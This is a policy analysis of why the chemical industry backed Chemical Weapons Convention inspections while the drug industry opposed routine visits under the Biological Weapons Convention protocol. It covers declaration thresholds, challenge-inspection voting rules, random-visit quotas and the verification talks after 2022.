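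The same inspection is much more informative when there is already good reason for suspicion. If intelligence suggests a 10 per cent chance that a site is in violation, a flag raises that to about 74 per cent. This supports PhRMA's demand for probable cause and fits Zelicoff's finding that only investigations of specific allegations could confirm or rule out a violation. Routine visits may still deter violators, but a flag from one should be treated as weak evidence until someone has followed it up.

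An inspector's report should describe what remains unexplained, such as a fermenter missing from the declaration, and not say whether the site passed or failed. The company should also be able to respond before other governments see the report. The draft that Dando examined partly provided for this by letting the visited state comment on the report and, if appropriate, have it kept confidential.

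Any follow-up should use different evidence, such as purchase records or interviews. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance of guilt would rise from 2.4 to about 38 per cent. But a second team looking at the same inhalation equipment would find it just as ambiguous as the first did, so its agreement would add very little.

A clean result also needs careful wording, because it does not prove innocence. In the example, it lowers the chance of guilt from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. David Franz, who led several UN inspections in Iraq, told Schmidt that he would not give anyone a clean bill of health, because they could start doing something else soon after the inspectors left. The reassurance that Majak hoped to offer American firms would therefore be modest. An inspectorate could also help by publishing how many queries it raises each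 year and how many have innocent explanations, so that the public would learn not to treat a query as a scandal.

### Why drug firms said they had more to lose

PhRMA argued that drug companies had far more valuable secrets than makers of bulk chemicals because developing a medicine takes so much research. Majak added that companies had already published much of what there was to know about chemical production, and that the remaining secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique that a company could easily withhold. Much less was public about biological production, and a company's most valuable information could be in the genes of a living organism.

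Inspectors at a chemical plant can check for missing material by comparing the quantity going in with the quantity coming out. This standard method does not work for microbes, which multiply. Inspectors would want to take samples instead, but anyone with a sample of a production organism could grow more of it. Majak concluded that sampling at biological sites was out of the question. Model weights present a similar problem.

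Rosenberg replied that the 2001 draft had dealt with this. It banned sampling during routine visits, required no confidential information in declarations and let the host country control access. She also noted that companies make most drugs chemically, so many of their plants already fell under the CWC and its challenge inspections. She considered routine inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far more intrusive than anything in the protocol.

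The FDA comparison is a good answer to complaints about disruption but a weaker answer to fears of espionage. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell its drugs, and FDA inspectors work for the company's own government, whereas the OPCW's more than 200 inspectors in 2000 came from about 60 countries. Rosenberg's better example is that regulators from countries that import American drugs also inspect American plants. Drug firms had more to lose than chemical firms if inspectors could take samples. Without sampling, the difference was much smaller, although an expert might still learn something from the equipment and records.

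### Is there evidence of espionage?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made the strongest version of the espionage argument, warning that trained foreign inspectors would instantly recognise any commercial secret they came across. This is plausible, but the evidence available in 2000 included no case of a company losing a secret in this way. The general fear has some basis, because the CIA did penetrate UN inspection teams in Iraq, but its target was a government.

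All seven companies in the GAO's study believed they had protected their secrets. One had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals out of sight, and another had kept sensitive information off its control room screens. By the time of the hearing, the Commerce Department had hosted ten industry inspections, and Majak said the department had not forced any company to disclose information. Inspectors had sometimes asked for more than the treaty allowed, and officials had helped the companies refuse or offer other evidence. Susan Koch of the Defense Department reported about 270 inspections and other on-site activities at its facilities under the CWC, with no known disclosure of sensitive information.

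These numbers offer limited reassurance. If one inspection in four leaked a secret, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no leaks in seven inspections. The Defense Department's record is longer, but 160 of its 270 activities were shifts of monitors at chemical weapons destruction plants, which have few commercial secrets to steal. A company may also never discover that someone has copied its information. Dando, who supported the protocol, conceded that a company could still lose a secret in an extreme case.

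But a company's risk also depends on how often inspectors come. If each visit carried a 1 per cent chance of a leak and a site received one visit every 20 years, the risk would average one in 2,000 a year. That is well below the one in 300 at which the hypothetical firm with one secret would accept inspection. PhRMA's fear was reasonable for frequent visits with sampling, but much less reasonable for the rare visits without compulsory sampling that Dando described.

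Some people in the industry seem to have been less worried than their association. Dando interviewed scientists at American companies and found that they were poorly informed about the negotiations but supported the measures. He concluded that factors other than the fear of losing secrets had strongly influenced the industry's leaders. A few years later, CSIS (2004), a Washington research centre, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections. The inspections were meant to test a proposal from earlier groups of industry experts, who had disputed the prevailing view that nobody could monitor the BWC effectively without compromising trade secrets.

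## How the chemical industry came to support inspections and the drug industry did not

In April 1997 the main trade association of American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve a treaty that would send foreign inspectors into its members' plants. By then the drug companies' association, PhRMA, was resisting routine visits under a planned protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Tucker, writing between 1997 and 2001, attributed much of the contrast to how US negotiators had treated the two industries, bringing in the chemical companies early and largely leaving out the drug companies. But the two cases also differed in other ways, some of which probably mattered as much.

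### Preparing the chemical treaty

Technical work on inspecting chemical plants began before any government formally asked industry for help. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts that SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, hosted experts from East and West between 1970 and 1972. They studied whether accounting for phosphorus could show that a country was not making nerve agents. Pugwash, an international disarmament movement, held workshops from 1974 and arranged visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States later in the decade. These meetings let negotiators and industry experts discuss ideas that governments were not yet ready to negotiate.

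In 1978 the US delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) to advise it. Trade associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own delegations. According to *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), negotiators shifted their attention from military to commercial plants in 1987, after the Soviet Union had agreed to declare its weapons stocks and production sites. American companies therefore had about nine years to learn the subject before the talks focused mainly on commercial plants.

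Chemical companies had good reason to follow the drafting closely, because one proposed ban could have cost some of them far more than any inspection. The Soviet Union's allies proposed to ban making any methylphosphorus compound, because nerve agents belong to that family. Western governments refused, arguing that the ban would cripple lawful production and stop research on a whole class of substances.

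In 1989 governments and companies met in Canberra for a conference against chemical weapons, where, in Trapp's account, the world's chemical industry fully supported a global ban. Two years later Ross and colleagues reported that the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) fully backed the treaty and would comply with all its verification measures, provided that the treaty protected confidential commercial information. The association then got much of what it wanted, and helped to shape the rules on confidentiality and managed access. Tucker attributes the CMA's later pledge of "unqualified support" to this involvement.

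The industry's own later account leaves out some of the bargaining. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper prepared for a 2008 review of the treaty, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members represent about 80 per cent of world chemical production, wrote that the industry had given the treaty full and unconditional support throughout. The ICCA also wrote that the industry expects in return rules that are manageable, protect business secrets and apply to competitors everywhere. It says the industry always understood routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than to catch violators. PhRMA held much the same view of what routine visits could detect but concluded that they were not worth having.

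### What the trial inspections tested

In 1988 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the chemical treaty, urged governments to hold national trial inspections. Seventeen states did so, each using its own citizens to inspect its own facilities. They wanted to learn how various kinds of inspection would work and how much effort they would take. By June 1991 Ross and colleagues had analysed more than 40 of these trials, at military and civilian sites, for a study for the US arms control agency of what the future inspectorate would need.

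The trials helped planners estimate staffing but did not settle how long an inspection should last. Recent estimates for the same type of commercial plant ranged from nine inspector-days (three inspectors for three days) to 50 (ten inspectors for five days). Ross and colleagues thought only a definite procedure for each type of site could make the estimates agree. Their plan allowed 25 inspector-days a year for each plant that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but are close to weapon agents. Companies faced the same uncertainty, since larger teams and longer visits would take up more of their employees' time.

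Trials with a country's own citizens also could not test the fear of foreign espionage. A separate exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union came closer. Between June 1990 and February 1991, Soviet delegations visited American military sites and two commercial plants, Akzo's in West Virginia and DuPont's in New Jersey. Executives from both companies later signed a letter asking the Senate to approve the treaty. The CMA already supported it, so the visits may not have persuaded the executives, but they evidently did not turn either company against the treaty.

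The association also ran its own tests, and its president, Frederick Webber, told senators that the industry had put the inspection and record-keeping rules through repeated live trials. In the best-documented case of a trial changing what companies had to do, the Commerce Department tested its declaration forms with companies and revised them in response to their comments. For more than 90 per cent of the sites that would have to report, the final form was three pages long and required little beyond a location, a contact and a production range.

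### The Senate fight of 1997

The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had joined. Two weeks earlier, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and an opponent of the treaty, held a hearing on how it would affect American business. The committee's transcript, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), shows that companies were divided.

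Webber brought a letter signed by about 40 members of the CMA's board. They argued that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, and that tests had convinced them its benefits far outweighed its costs. Helms had opened the hearing by pointing out that the association had only 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Webber said that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million, and that only about 200 facilities, most of them owned by CMA members, would have to both report and accept inspections. If he was right, the companies that expected most of the inspections were largely the ones supporting the treaty, and many of the others would do little more than fill in a short form.

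Several firms still objected. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings and employed 1,100 people, had put off building another half a million square feet of factory space because he worried about surprise inspections. He didn't even let the suppliers of his machines into his plants. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, answered that Spears would face no inspections. Biden was right about routine inspections, from which plastics makers were exempt, but a challenge inspection can go to any site. The United States Business and Industrial Council, which spoke for more than 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, warned that a single inspection could cost $10,000 to $500,000. None of the seven companies in the GAO's study later reported a cost above $107,000.

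Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, made a more careful case. Dixie produced none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists, but it would still have to declare that it made organic chemicals, which would expose it to inspection. Johnson did not mind the paperwork, but he worried that an inspector who watched a reactor would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. He said makers of bulk chemicals could tolerate this because they competed on scale and location, and anyone could buy their processes or look them up. Dixie's business, however, depended on processes it had developed itself.

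Officials replied that plants like Dixie's would have no inspections for the first three years, and Biden said that there would then be at most 20 a year. Spread evenly over about 1,800 companies, that is one visit every 90 years. Johnson's objection still has some force. The hypothetical firm with one secret, described earlier, would accept a yearly leak risk of about one in 300. At one visit every 90 years, it could accept a risk of up to roughly 30 per cent per visit. Johnson thought a loss highly probable, so his support depended on whether Dixie could keep inspectors away from the reactor controls. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for the inspections, promised to agree on such limits with each company in advance.

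The CMA's members were not unanimous. A witness read a letter of concern from the president of Sterling Chemicals, and Webber answered that another senior Sterling executive had signed the board's letter the day before. Donald Rumsfeld, an opponent of the treaty who had been defense secretary and had run a drug company, offered an explanation for the big companies' support. He argued that large firms cope with regulation so much better than small ones that it keeps competitors out. That advantage may have made the treaty easier for large firms to accept. But a three-page form is probably not much of a barrier, and the larger companies would face most of the inspections.

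Trade restrictions also gave the industry a reason to support ratification. The treaty limits its members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American companies stood to lose business if the Senate refused. RPC's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing from the Senate's Republican Policy Committee, describes the dispute over how much. The CMA said that about $600 million of trade a year was at risk. Critics pointed to the association's latest upper estimate for exports, which was only $227 million, or 0.38 per cent of US chemical exports. That figure leaves out imports, of which the CMA estimated that up to $426 million could be affected, making about $650 million in all.

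That was a small sum for an industry with yearly sales of $365 billion, and the CMA had supported the treaty long before the vote. The penalties therefore can't explain most of its support. But they did raise B, the benefit of accepting inspection in the inequality used earlier, because rejecting the treaty would now leave companies worse off than before.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Tucker considers the industry's endorsement crucial, which is plausible because the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. The endorsement also made it harder for opponents to claim that they spoke for business.

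### The biological protocol, 1995 to 2001

Negotiations on the BWC protocol began in January 1995, and more than 50 countries took part. For the first three years, the deadlock in Washington kept the US delegation from even circulating substantive policy papers. PhRMA's leaders, meanwhile, had approved a position by May 1996. By September 1997 the draft protocol ran to 253 pages, much of it rival proposals in brackets.

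The secretaries of defense, state and commerce finally agreed on a compromise US position in January 1998, without consulting PhRMA. The compromise still gave the drug companies much of what they wanted. The United States would oppose random visits, insist on strong protection for business secrets, and require a majority of the future organisation's governing council to approve each challenge inspection. PhRMA still criticised the plan, mainly because it included compulsory visits to clear up doubtful declarations. Tucker thought that excluding the association had deepened its distrust of the officials in charge, and warned that the bad relationship could prevent the Senate from ever approving a protocol.

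In 1999 Congress passed a law requiring trial inspections to test what a protocol would mean for American sites, but the executive branch did not carry them out. Earlier American practice inspections could not replace these trials because they ended before negotiators had a consolidated draft to test. The new trials could have helped establish facts that PhRMA and its critics disputed, such as how often a compliant plant would look suspicious and what an inspector could learn without taking samples.

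In the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text to replace the bracketed draft. It included routine visits, which the United States had opposed since 1998, but banned sampling during them. George W. Bush's new administration found 37 serious problems in the text. In July the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it and that redrafting would not help. His reasons included risks to national security and confidential business information. The talks stopped soon afterwards.

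### Did early involvement make the difference?

The two industries had very different amounts of time to influence the rules:

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's role with US negotiators | Invited to advise in 1978 | Largely excluded as late as 1998 |
| Trials of the draft rules | More than 40 by mid-1991, in 17 states | US trials required by law in 1999, never held |
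| Finished text | 1992 | Chairman's compromise, 2001 |
| Trade association's position | Conditional support by 1991, unqualified by ratification | Opposed to routine visits from 1996 |

The best evidence for Tucker's explanation is how the CMA's position changed. Webber told the Senate that his industry had begun with many of the same concerns the treaty's critics were now raising. Its top priority was protecting confidential information, and it believed the final text did so. Involvement seems to have both built trust between officials and companies and given the companies rules they could accept. Friendly meetings without changes to the text would probably have achieved much less.

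The timing fits less neatly for the drug industry, because PhRMA took its position against routine visits in 1996 and its exclusion from the January 1998 decision cannot have caused it. Neglect during the first year of talks might have contributed, but the association may simply have reached its own view of the risks. PhRMA also remained dissatisfied when the government adopted several of its preferences in 1998.

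The chemical industry's openness to inspection may have been partly a cause of the invitation to the CMA as well as a result of it. American chemical plants were receiving Pugwash visitors at about the time the delegation approached the CMA, so the industry may already have been fairly open to inspection, and governments find it easier to invite an association they expect to be helpful.

Industry experts helped to plan trial inspections in 2004, which supports Tucker's view. Some people in the industry were willing to work on the problem when they were given a part in the design. But people who attend such meetings are likely to be more sympathetic to inspections than their colleagues, and these experts could not commit their companies.

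### The rival explanations

A trade association's opposition and a government's rejection are separate outcomes, and they may have had different causes.

The difficulty of verifying biology could have contributed to both. Pentagon officials still regarded the BWC as essentially unverifiable after the compromise of 1998. But three former defense secretaries told the Senate in 1997 that the chemical treaty was also unverifiable, and the Senate approved it anyway. Britain, which has a large drug industry, also favoured random visits under the protocol. Biology made inspections harder to design and their benefits harder to demonstrate, but governments drew different conclusions from the same science.

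Biodefence secrecy explains the US government's behaviour better than it explains PhRMA's. In 1998, Britain proposed that declarations describe nearby buildings as well as the relevant laboratory. The United States objected strongly because its defence laboratories contained sensitive facilities unrelated to the treaty. Secrecy was less of a problem for its chemical weapons because it was already destroying them. The Departments of Defense and Energy would have had reasons to resist an intrusive protocol even if every drug company had welcomed one.

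Disputes over export controls made agreement harder, though they do not explain PhRMA's views on inspections. Brazil, China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted to end controls on trade in pathogens and equipment between BWC members. They objected above all to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which 30 industrialised states coordinated such controls. Western governments considered the controls essential. India proposed restricting trade only with countries outside the protocol, which might have given companies an incentive like the one the chemical treaty had created. But the proposal would have replaced the Australia Group's controls, so Western states were unlikely to accept it.

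The change of administration clearly affected how the talks ended, but it is less clear that it changed the result. The Clinton administration had also opposed random visits, so to accept Tóth's text it would have had to reverse its policy and then find 67 votes in the Senate. Treaties can also survive a change of president, as the chemical convention did. Reagan's government proposed it in 1984, George H. W. Bush signed it in 1993 and Clinton secured its ratification.

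Different commercial stakes are the strongest rival explanation for PhRMA's attitude. Dixie Chemical belonged to the industry that supported inspections, but its objection was much like PhRMA's. Its work was also more like a drug company's than a bulk producer's, because it relied on processes it had developed itself and could not license without giving up its advantage. This suggests that the value of the secrets at a site predicts a company's view better than its industry does. But some of the CMA's supporters had valuable secrets too. An executive at Bayer, which made medicines as well as chemicals, signed the 1997 letter. High stakes seem to make companies demand better protection, but not to determine whether they will accept an inspection that provides it.

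### What two cases can show

The chemical and drug industries differ on all six possible explanations, including early involvement. Any one of the six, or any combination, could account for the different results, and comparing the two outcomes cannot rule out any of these. To do that, a researcher would need further cases, such as a government consulting early with an industry that has valuable secrets, or ignoring one that has few.

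The Chemical Manufacturers Association attached a condition to its support, helped write rules that met the condition, and then dropped the condition. This is reasonably good evidence that negotiation can turn conditional support into active support. The chemical case also shows that a large private industry can campaign for inspections of its own plants, which someone reading only the statements of PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, might have doubted.

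The stakes probably explain why PhRMA asked for such strict limits, and poor consultation helps explain why nobody found a compromise with it. The government's own concerns were probably enough to defeat the protocol, because the Departments of Defense and Energy would have wanted to shield their laboratories even if PhRMA had endorsed Tóth's text. Involving companies early therefore seems useful for winning their support, but it cannot secure a treaty that the government does not want.

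### The biological talks since 2022

Verification did not return to the BWC's formal agenda until 2022, when a review conference set up the current working group. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said this had broken a 21-year deadlock.

The United States then surprised many delegations when President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the details of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) was more sceptical, though it noted that the United States seemed to be dropping more than two decades of opposition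 to verification machinery.

The plan soon became broader and less definite. In a statement to a UN committee in October, the United States (2025) described a set of modern tools, especially AI, for enforcement, verification and implementation. On 15 December it hosted a discussion in Geneva with Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary for arms control. The invitation, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. CBW Events (2025) saw DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level interest but found many aspects of the proposal unresolved.

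Such a system would require little from companies if its software searched only scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. If it also needed production records or genetic sequences from their plants, PhRMA's old objections would apply again, and companies would want to know who held the data and how often the software wrongly flagged a site.

The formal talks have moved slowly. The working group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), so it scheduled further sessions for 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal meetings. On the last day they settled almost all of a passage listing what future discussions of verification might cover. But the draft would only create another working group to hold those discussions, not start inspections,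 and delegations still disagreed about whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding.

The percentage makes agreement look closer than it is. CBW Events explains that states have accepted each passage only on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report, so they may abandon all of it if they do not settle the last few disputes. One dispute is over trade restrictions, which also divided negotiators in the 1990s. Some delegations had accepted wording informally but would not confirm it in the full meeting in August, which visibly frustrated the chairman. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also questions whether the group, with five negotiating days left, had made enough progress to finish on time.

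Drug and biotechnology companies have had little visible part in this process. CBW Events' daily reports from August do not mention any company or trade association in the verification talks. During the same session, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) and the convention's secretariat held two discussions for a wider range of participants, but these dealt with scientific tools and a scientific advisory body. Involving companies sooner this time would not be hard, since governments have not yet begun to draft inspection rules. The CMA joined at a similarly early stage in 1978.

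Bencini warned in August that if the group's last session, in December 2026, ends without agreement, the process could collapse and the work of the past few years might be wasted. Some delegates already wonder privately whether another forum would work better. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Working through it could improve investigations of suspected attacks, but the protocol has no provisions for inspecting the companies that make vaccines and drugs.

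## What must be declared and what triggers a visit

Governments have to decide which sites must be declared and what triggers a visit to one of them. Both decisions affect companies. The first determines which firms may receive routine visits. If the second lets a foreign government single out a firm, that firm may have to host inspectors for reasons unrelated to weapons.

### How the chemical treaty sorts sites

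OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ranks chemicals by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sarin and the plant poison ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals of this kind that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene.

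The class "other chemical production facilities" covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule, because their equipment might also be able to make weapon ingredients. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Dixie Chemical, the Texas firm that worried about inspectors watching its reactors, belonged to this class.

The convention's Verification Annex sets the amounts and limits below. The inspection counts come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

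| Class | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Limit on routine inspections | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection | No fixed number; depends on risk | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Two a year per site | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Two a year per site, within a national limit | 10 |
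| Other production facilities | Over 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Two a year per site, within the same national limit | 130 |

Many small producers must file declarations but are not subject to routine inspection, because the threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a site must be declared at 30 tonnes and becomes open to inspection at 200 tonnes.

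The form can still be sensitive because part of it covers future plans. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, states must report the past year's activities within 90 days of its end. They must report planned activities at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days for Schedules 2 and 3. A competitor would learn more from next year's production plan than from last year's total. Makers of unlisted chemicals, who receive most of the inspections, report only the past year.

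The thresholds do not cover small quantities of an unlisted poison. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The OPCW's Director-General said it was more toxic than the nerve agent VX and confirmed that using it to kill would count as using a chemical weapon. But epibatidine is not on any schedule, and a laboratory making a few grams would fall far below the 200-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals.

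### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, almost two-thirds of them at plants in the residual class. It carried out 241 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and India urged it to return to that number in *Agenda Item 13* (2025). The budget that member states adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

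In March 2026 the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent inspectors from completing that year's programme. They had carried out 45 inspections by then, a little over a fifth of the target in just under a fifth of the year, so they were still on schedule. A particular plant's chance of a visit also depends on how many plants are open to inspection, which the Director-General did not say.

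As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW's inspectors rehearse them in exercises. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025.

### Where research ends and development begins

Sorting biological sites is harder. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development of weapons but not research, and in a modern company research and development overlap. The American industry experts who planned trial inspections in 2004 also tried to draw a line between the two that inspectors could use, and CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) records their reasoning.

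George Robertson explained that researchers improve an organism, while developers try to grow it on a larger scale. Companies do the larger-scale work in pilot plants, which range from a couple of litres to 40,000 litres or more and so overlap with factories in size. Another expert described a new building that housed research, development and scale-up together, and could also make medicine for sale if the company's factory couldn't make enough. A company's name for a building is therefore a poor guide to what happens inside it.

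The experts decided that inspectors should look for scale-up work with dangerous organisms. A site would qualify if it worked with an agent on the US government's lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, or with a close relative or harmless stand-in, and had grown a total of 10 trillion cells. A 10-litre fermenter can hold roughly that many, since bacteria reach at most about a trillion cells per litre.

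The experts counted the accumulated total because a limit on batch size would be easy to avoid. Suppose a limit applied only to fermenters of 10 litres or more. A site that grew nine litres every week would never reach it, but would produce 468 litres in a year. Under the experts' rule, the site would cross the threshold with its second batch, at about 18 trillion cells. The CWC's thresholds are similarly set in tonnes per year, regardless of reactor size.

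The BWC protocol's negotiators had been considering a measure based on equipment. One version of the 1998 draft, which Dando reproduces, covered sites that worked with listed agents and had at least 100 litres of fermenter capacity. Tucker thought a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. A site with only that fermenter would have been exempt under the draft, but the experts' rule would have covered it once it filled a fifth of the vessel.

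But an accumulated total is harder to check, because an inspector can see a fermenter but can learn about last year's batches only from records that a violator could falsify. The rule also needs a counting period. Without one, a laboratory that grew a tenth of a litre a week for ordinary experiments would reach the threshold after about two years. A yearly count would avoid this but would let a patient violator stay below the threshold.

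The boundary also leaves out some alarming work. Scientists can make a pathogen more infectious or resistant to drugs in volumes far below 10 litres, which is research by Robertson's definition. A government that did such work for hostile purposes would not have to declare the site, though it would still be breaking the treaty, since holding an agent without a peaceful justification is illegal in any quantity. To cover this work, the 1998 draft included a separate trigger for genetic changes meant to make organisms more harmful, but negotiators had not agreed on the wording.

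The two approaches also differed on food companies. The draft exempted plants that used their fermenters only for products such as food, drink, soap or fertiliser, which kept the list short. The experts wanted agricultural, food and enzyme companies to face inspections too, because their plants had the same capabilities as a drug company's. Drug companies had a commercial interest in spreading the burden, but the argument is sound, because a violator looking for cover would otherwise choose an exempt industry.

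How much a company has to write down is a separate question from whether it has to declare at all. The draft form had about 20 technical and general questions, and a company could answer many of them with yes, no or a range, such as "10,000s of litres" of culture medium. The 2004 experts wanted factories to report only the type and quantity of their products. In return, they were willing to host inspectors for about five days, up from two in the 2001 draft. This suggests that some companies would rather explain their work to a visitor than put it in a file that other governments can read.

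### Random, clarification and challenge visits

In a random visit, the inspectorate picks a site from the list by lot and checks that its declaration is accurate. Most of Europe, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa favoured such visits under the BWC protocol. They argued partly that a standing inspectorate needs regular work and that challenge inspections would be too rare to provide it.

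Dando expected about 20 random visits a year at first, and no more than 70 later. He estimated that 1,600 to 3,200 sites would be declared, so each site's yearly chance of a random visit would be between 0.6 and 4.4 per cent.

A clarification visit starts with a declaration that looks wrong or incomplete. If a government noticed that a laboratory was missing from another state's declaration, for example, it would first ask that state about it, and the answers would resolve many cases. If they didn't, inspectors could visit even if no one had formally alleged a violation. The United States proposed these visits in 1998 as a substitute for random ones, but most countries that favoured random visits wanted both.

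Negotiators had not settled whether clarification visits could go to undeclared sites or who could request them. Britain wanted both governments and the inspectorate's staff to be able to do so. Some countries objected that staff who both raised suspicions and investigated them would lose their neutrality.

The OPCW's requests for clarification and its visits kept doubts about Syria's declarations on record for a decade, but could not make a hostile government answer truthfully. Since 2014 its staff have reported 26 unresolved issues in the declarations, and by March 2026 they had closed seven. The former government had repeatedly tried to mislead them. Access improved only after that government fell in December 2024, and inspectors have since visited 20 places, at least two of which Syria may have to declare.

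Almost every delegation in the BWC talks accepted the need for challenge inspections, which require an accusation. The delegations disagreed about how many governments should have to approve one.

### Votes to start and votes to stop

Under green-light approval, a challenge inspection can begin only if enough members of the governing council vote for it. Under red-light approval, it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Tucker reports that countries most concerned about catching violators preferred red-light approval, while those most concerned about frivolous or abusive requests preferred green-light approval.

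Under the CWC's red-light procedure, a request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. In the BWC talks, the United States wanted a green-light procedure, in which a request would need approval by a simple majority, while PhRMA wanted the threshold for approval to be three-quarters. Supporters of the green light cited the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, whose negotiators had compromised at about 60 per cent after some proposed 51 and others 75.

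Members who abstain can decide the result. The table applies the American and PhRMA proposals to the 51-member council in the 2001 draft.

| Rule | Votes needed | Effect of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, red light, 41 members | 31 to stop | 11 abstentions let the inspection proceed |
| US proposal, green light, 51 members | 26 to start | 26 abstentions prevent it |
| Test ban treaty, green light, 51 members | 30 to start | 22 abstentions prevent it |
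| PhRMA proposal, green light, 51 members | 39 to start | 13 abstentions prevent it |

Many governments would rather abstain than offend either side in a dispute between two others. Abstentions would help the accuser under a red-light system, where a vote is needed to stop an inspection, and the accused under a green-light system, where a vote is needed to approve one. Even a simple majority rule would therefore work very differently under the two systems, and the choice between them may matter more than the percentage of votes required.

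Russia preferred to leave complaints with the UN Security Council, where it could veto an inspection of its own territory.

A voting rule also affects how much evidence an accuser needs. In January 1998 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, proposed that a state asking for an investigation of a suspicious disease outbreak should first show that the outbreak was not natural. Some Western delegations objected that this was circular, since the investigation was supposed to determine that. PhRMA's demand for probable cause is less extreme but creates the same problem when most of the evidence is inside the plant.

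### Fifty random visits a year

Random visits need no vote, but governments still have to decide how to share them out. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 a year, ten for each of five regional blocs. The table below compares Sweden's plan with one that gives every site the same chance of a visit. It assumes 1,000 declared sites worldwide and uses invented numbers for two of the blocs.

| | Bloc with 500 sites | Bloc with 20 sites |
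|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas: visits a year | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly chance per site | 2% | 50% |
| Average time between visits | 50 years | 2 years |
| Shared by number of sites: visits a year | 25 | 1 |
| Yearly chance per site | 5% | 5% |
| Average time between visits | 20 years | 20 years |

The non-aligned states called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted the number of visits to depend on how many sites each state declared. In the example, a vaccine plant in the smaller bloc is 25 times as likely to receive inspectors as an identical plant in the larger one, although it is no more suspicious.

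But allocating visits by number of sites would raise the larger bloc's total from 10 to 25, and Western countries would probably have had most of the declared sites. PhRMA opposed random visits even at the lower rate, so a change that satisfied developing states would have strengthened the American drug industry's objection.

A serious argument for equal quotas is that the treaty is meant to check governments, and a government can hide a programme in any plant. If a whole bloc received only one visit a year, most governments in the bloc would go years without an inspection.

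The same quarrel affected which sites had to be declared. Industrialised countries wanted criteria that left out many low-risk Western drug plants, and developing countries were unlikely to accept declaring a disproportionate share of their own plants. Under equal quotas, leaving plants out would also have made visits more likely for the companies still on the list. If the larger bloc cut its list from 500 sites to 250, each remaining site's chance would double to 4 per cent.

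The CWC's formula falls between the two. For Schedule 3 sites and the residual class, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 20 sites could therefore receive up to four inspections, or one for every five sites. One with 500 could receive 20, or one for every 25. These rates differ fivefold, whereas they would differ 25-fold if both countries received the same number of inspections. A similar formula might have helped in the BWC talks, though it would not have satisfied anyone who rejected random visits altogether.

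### A violator inside a declared plant

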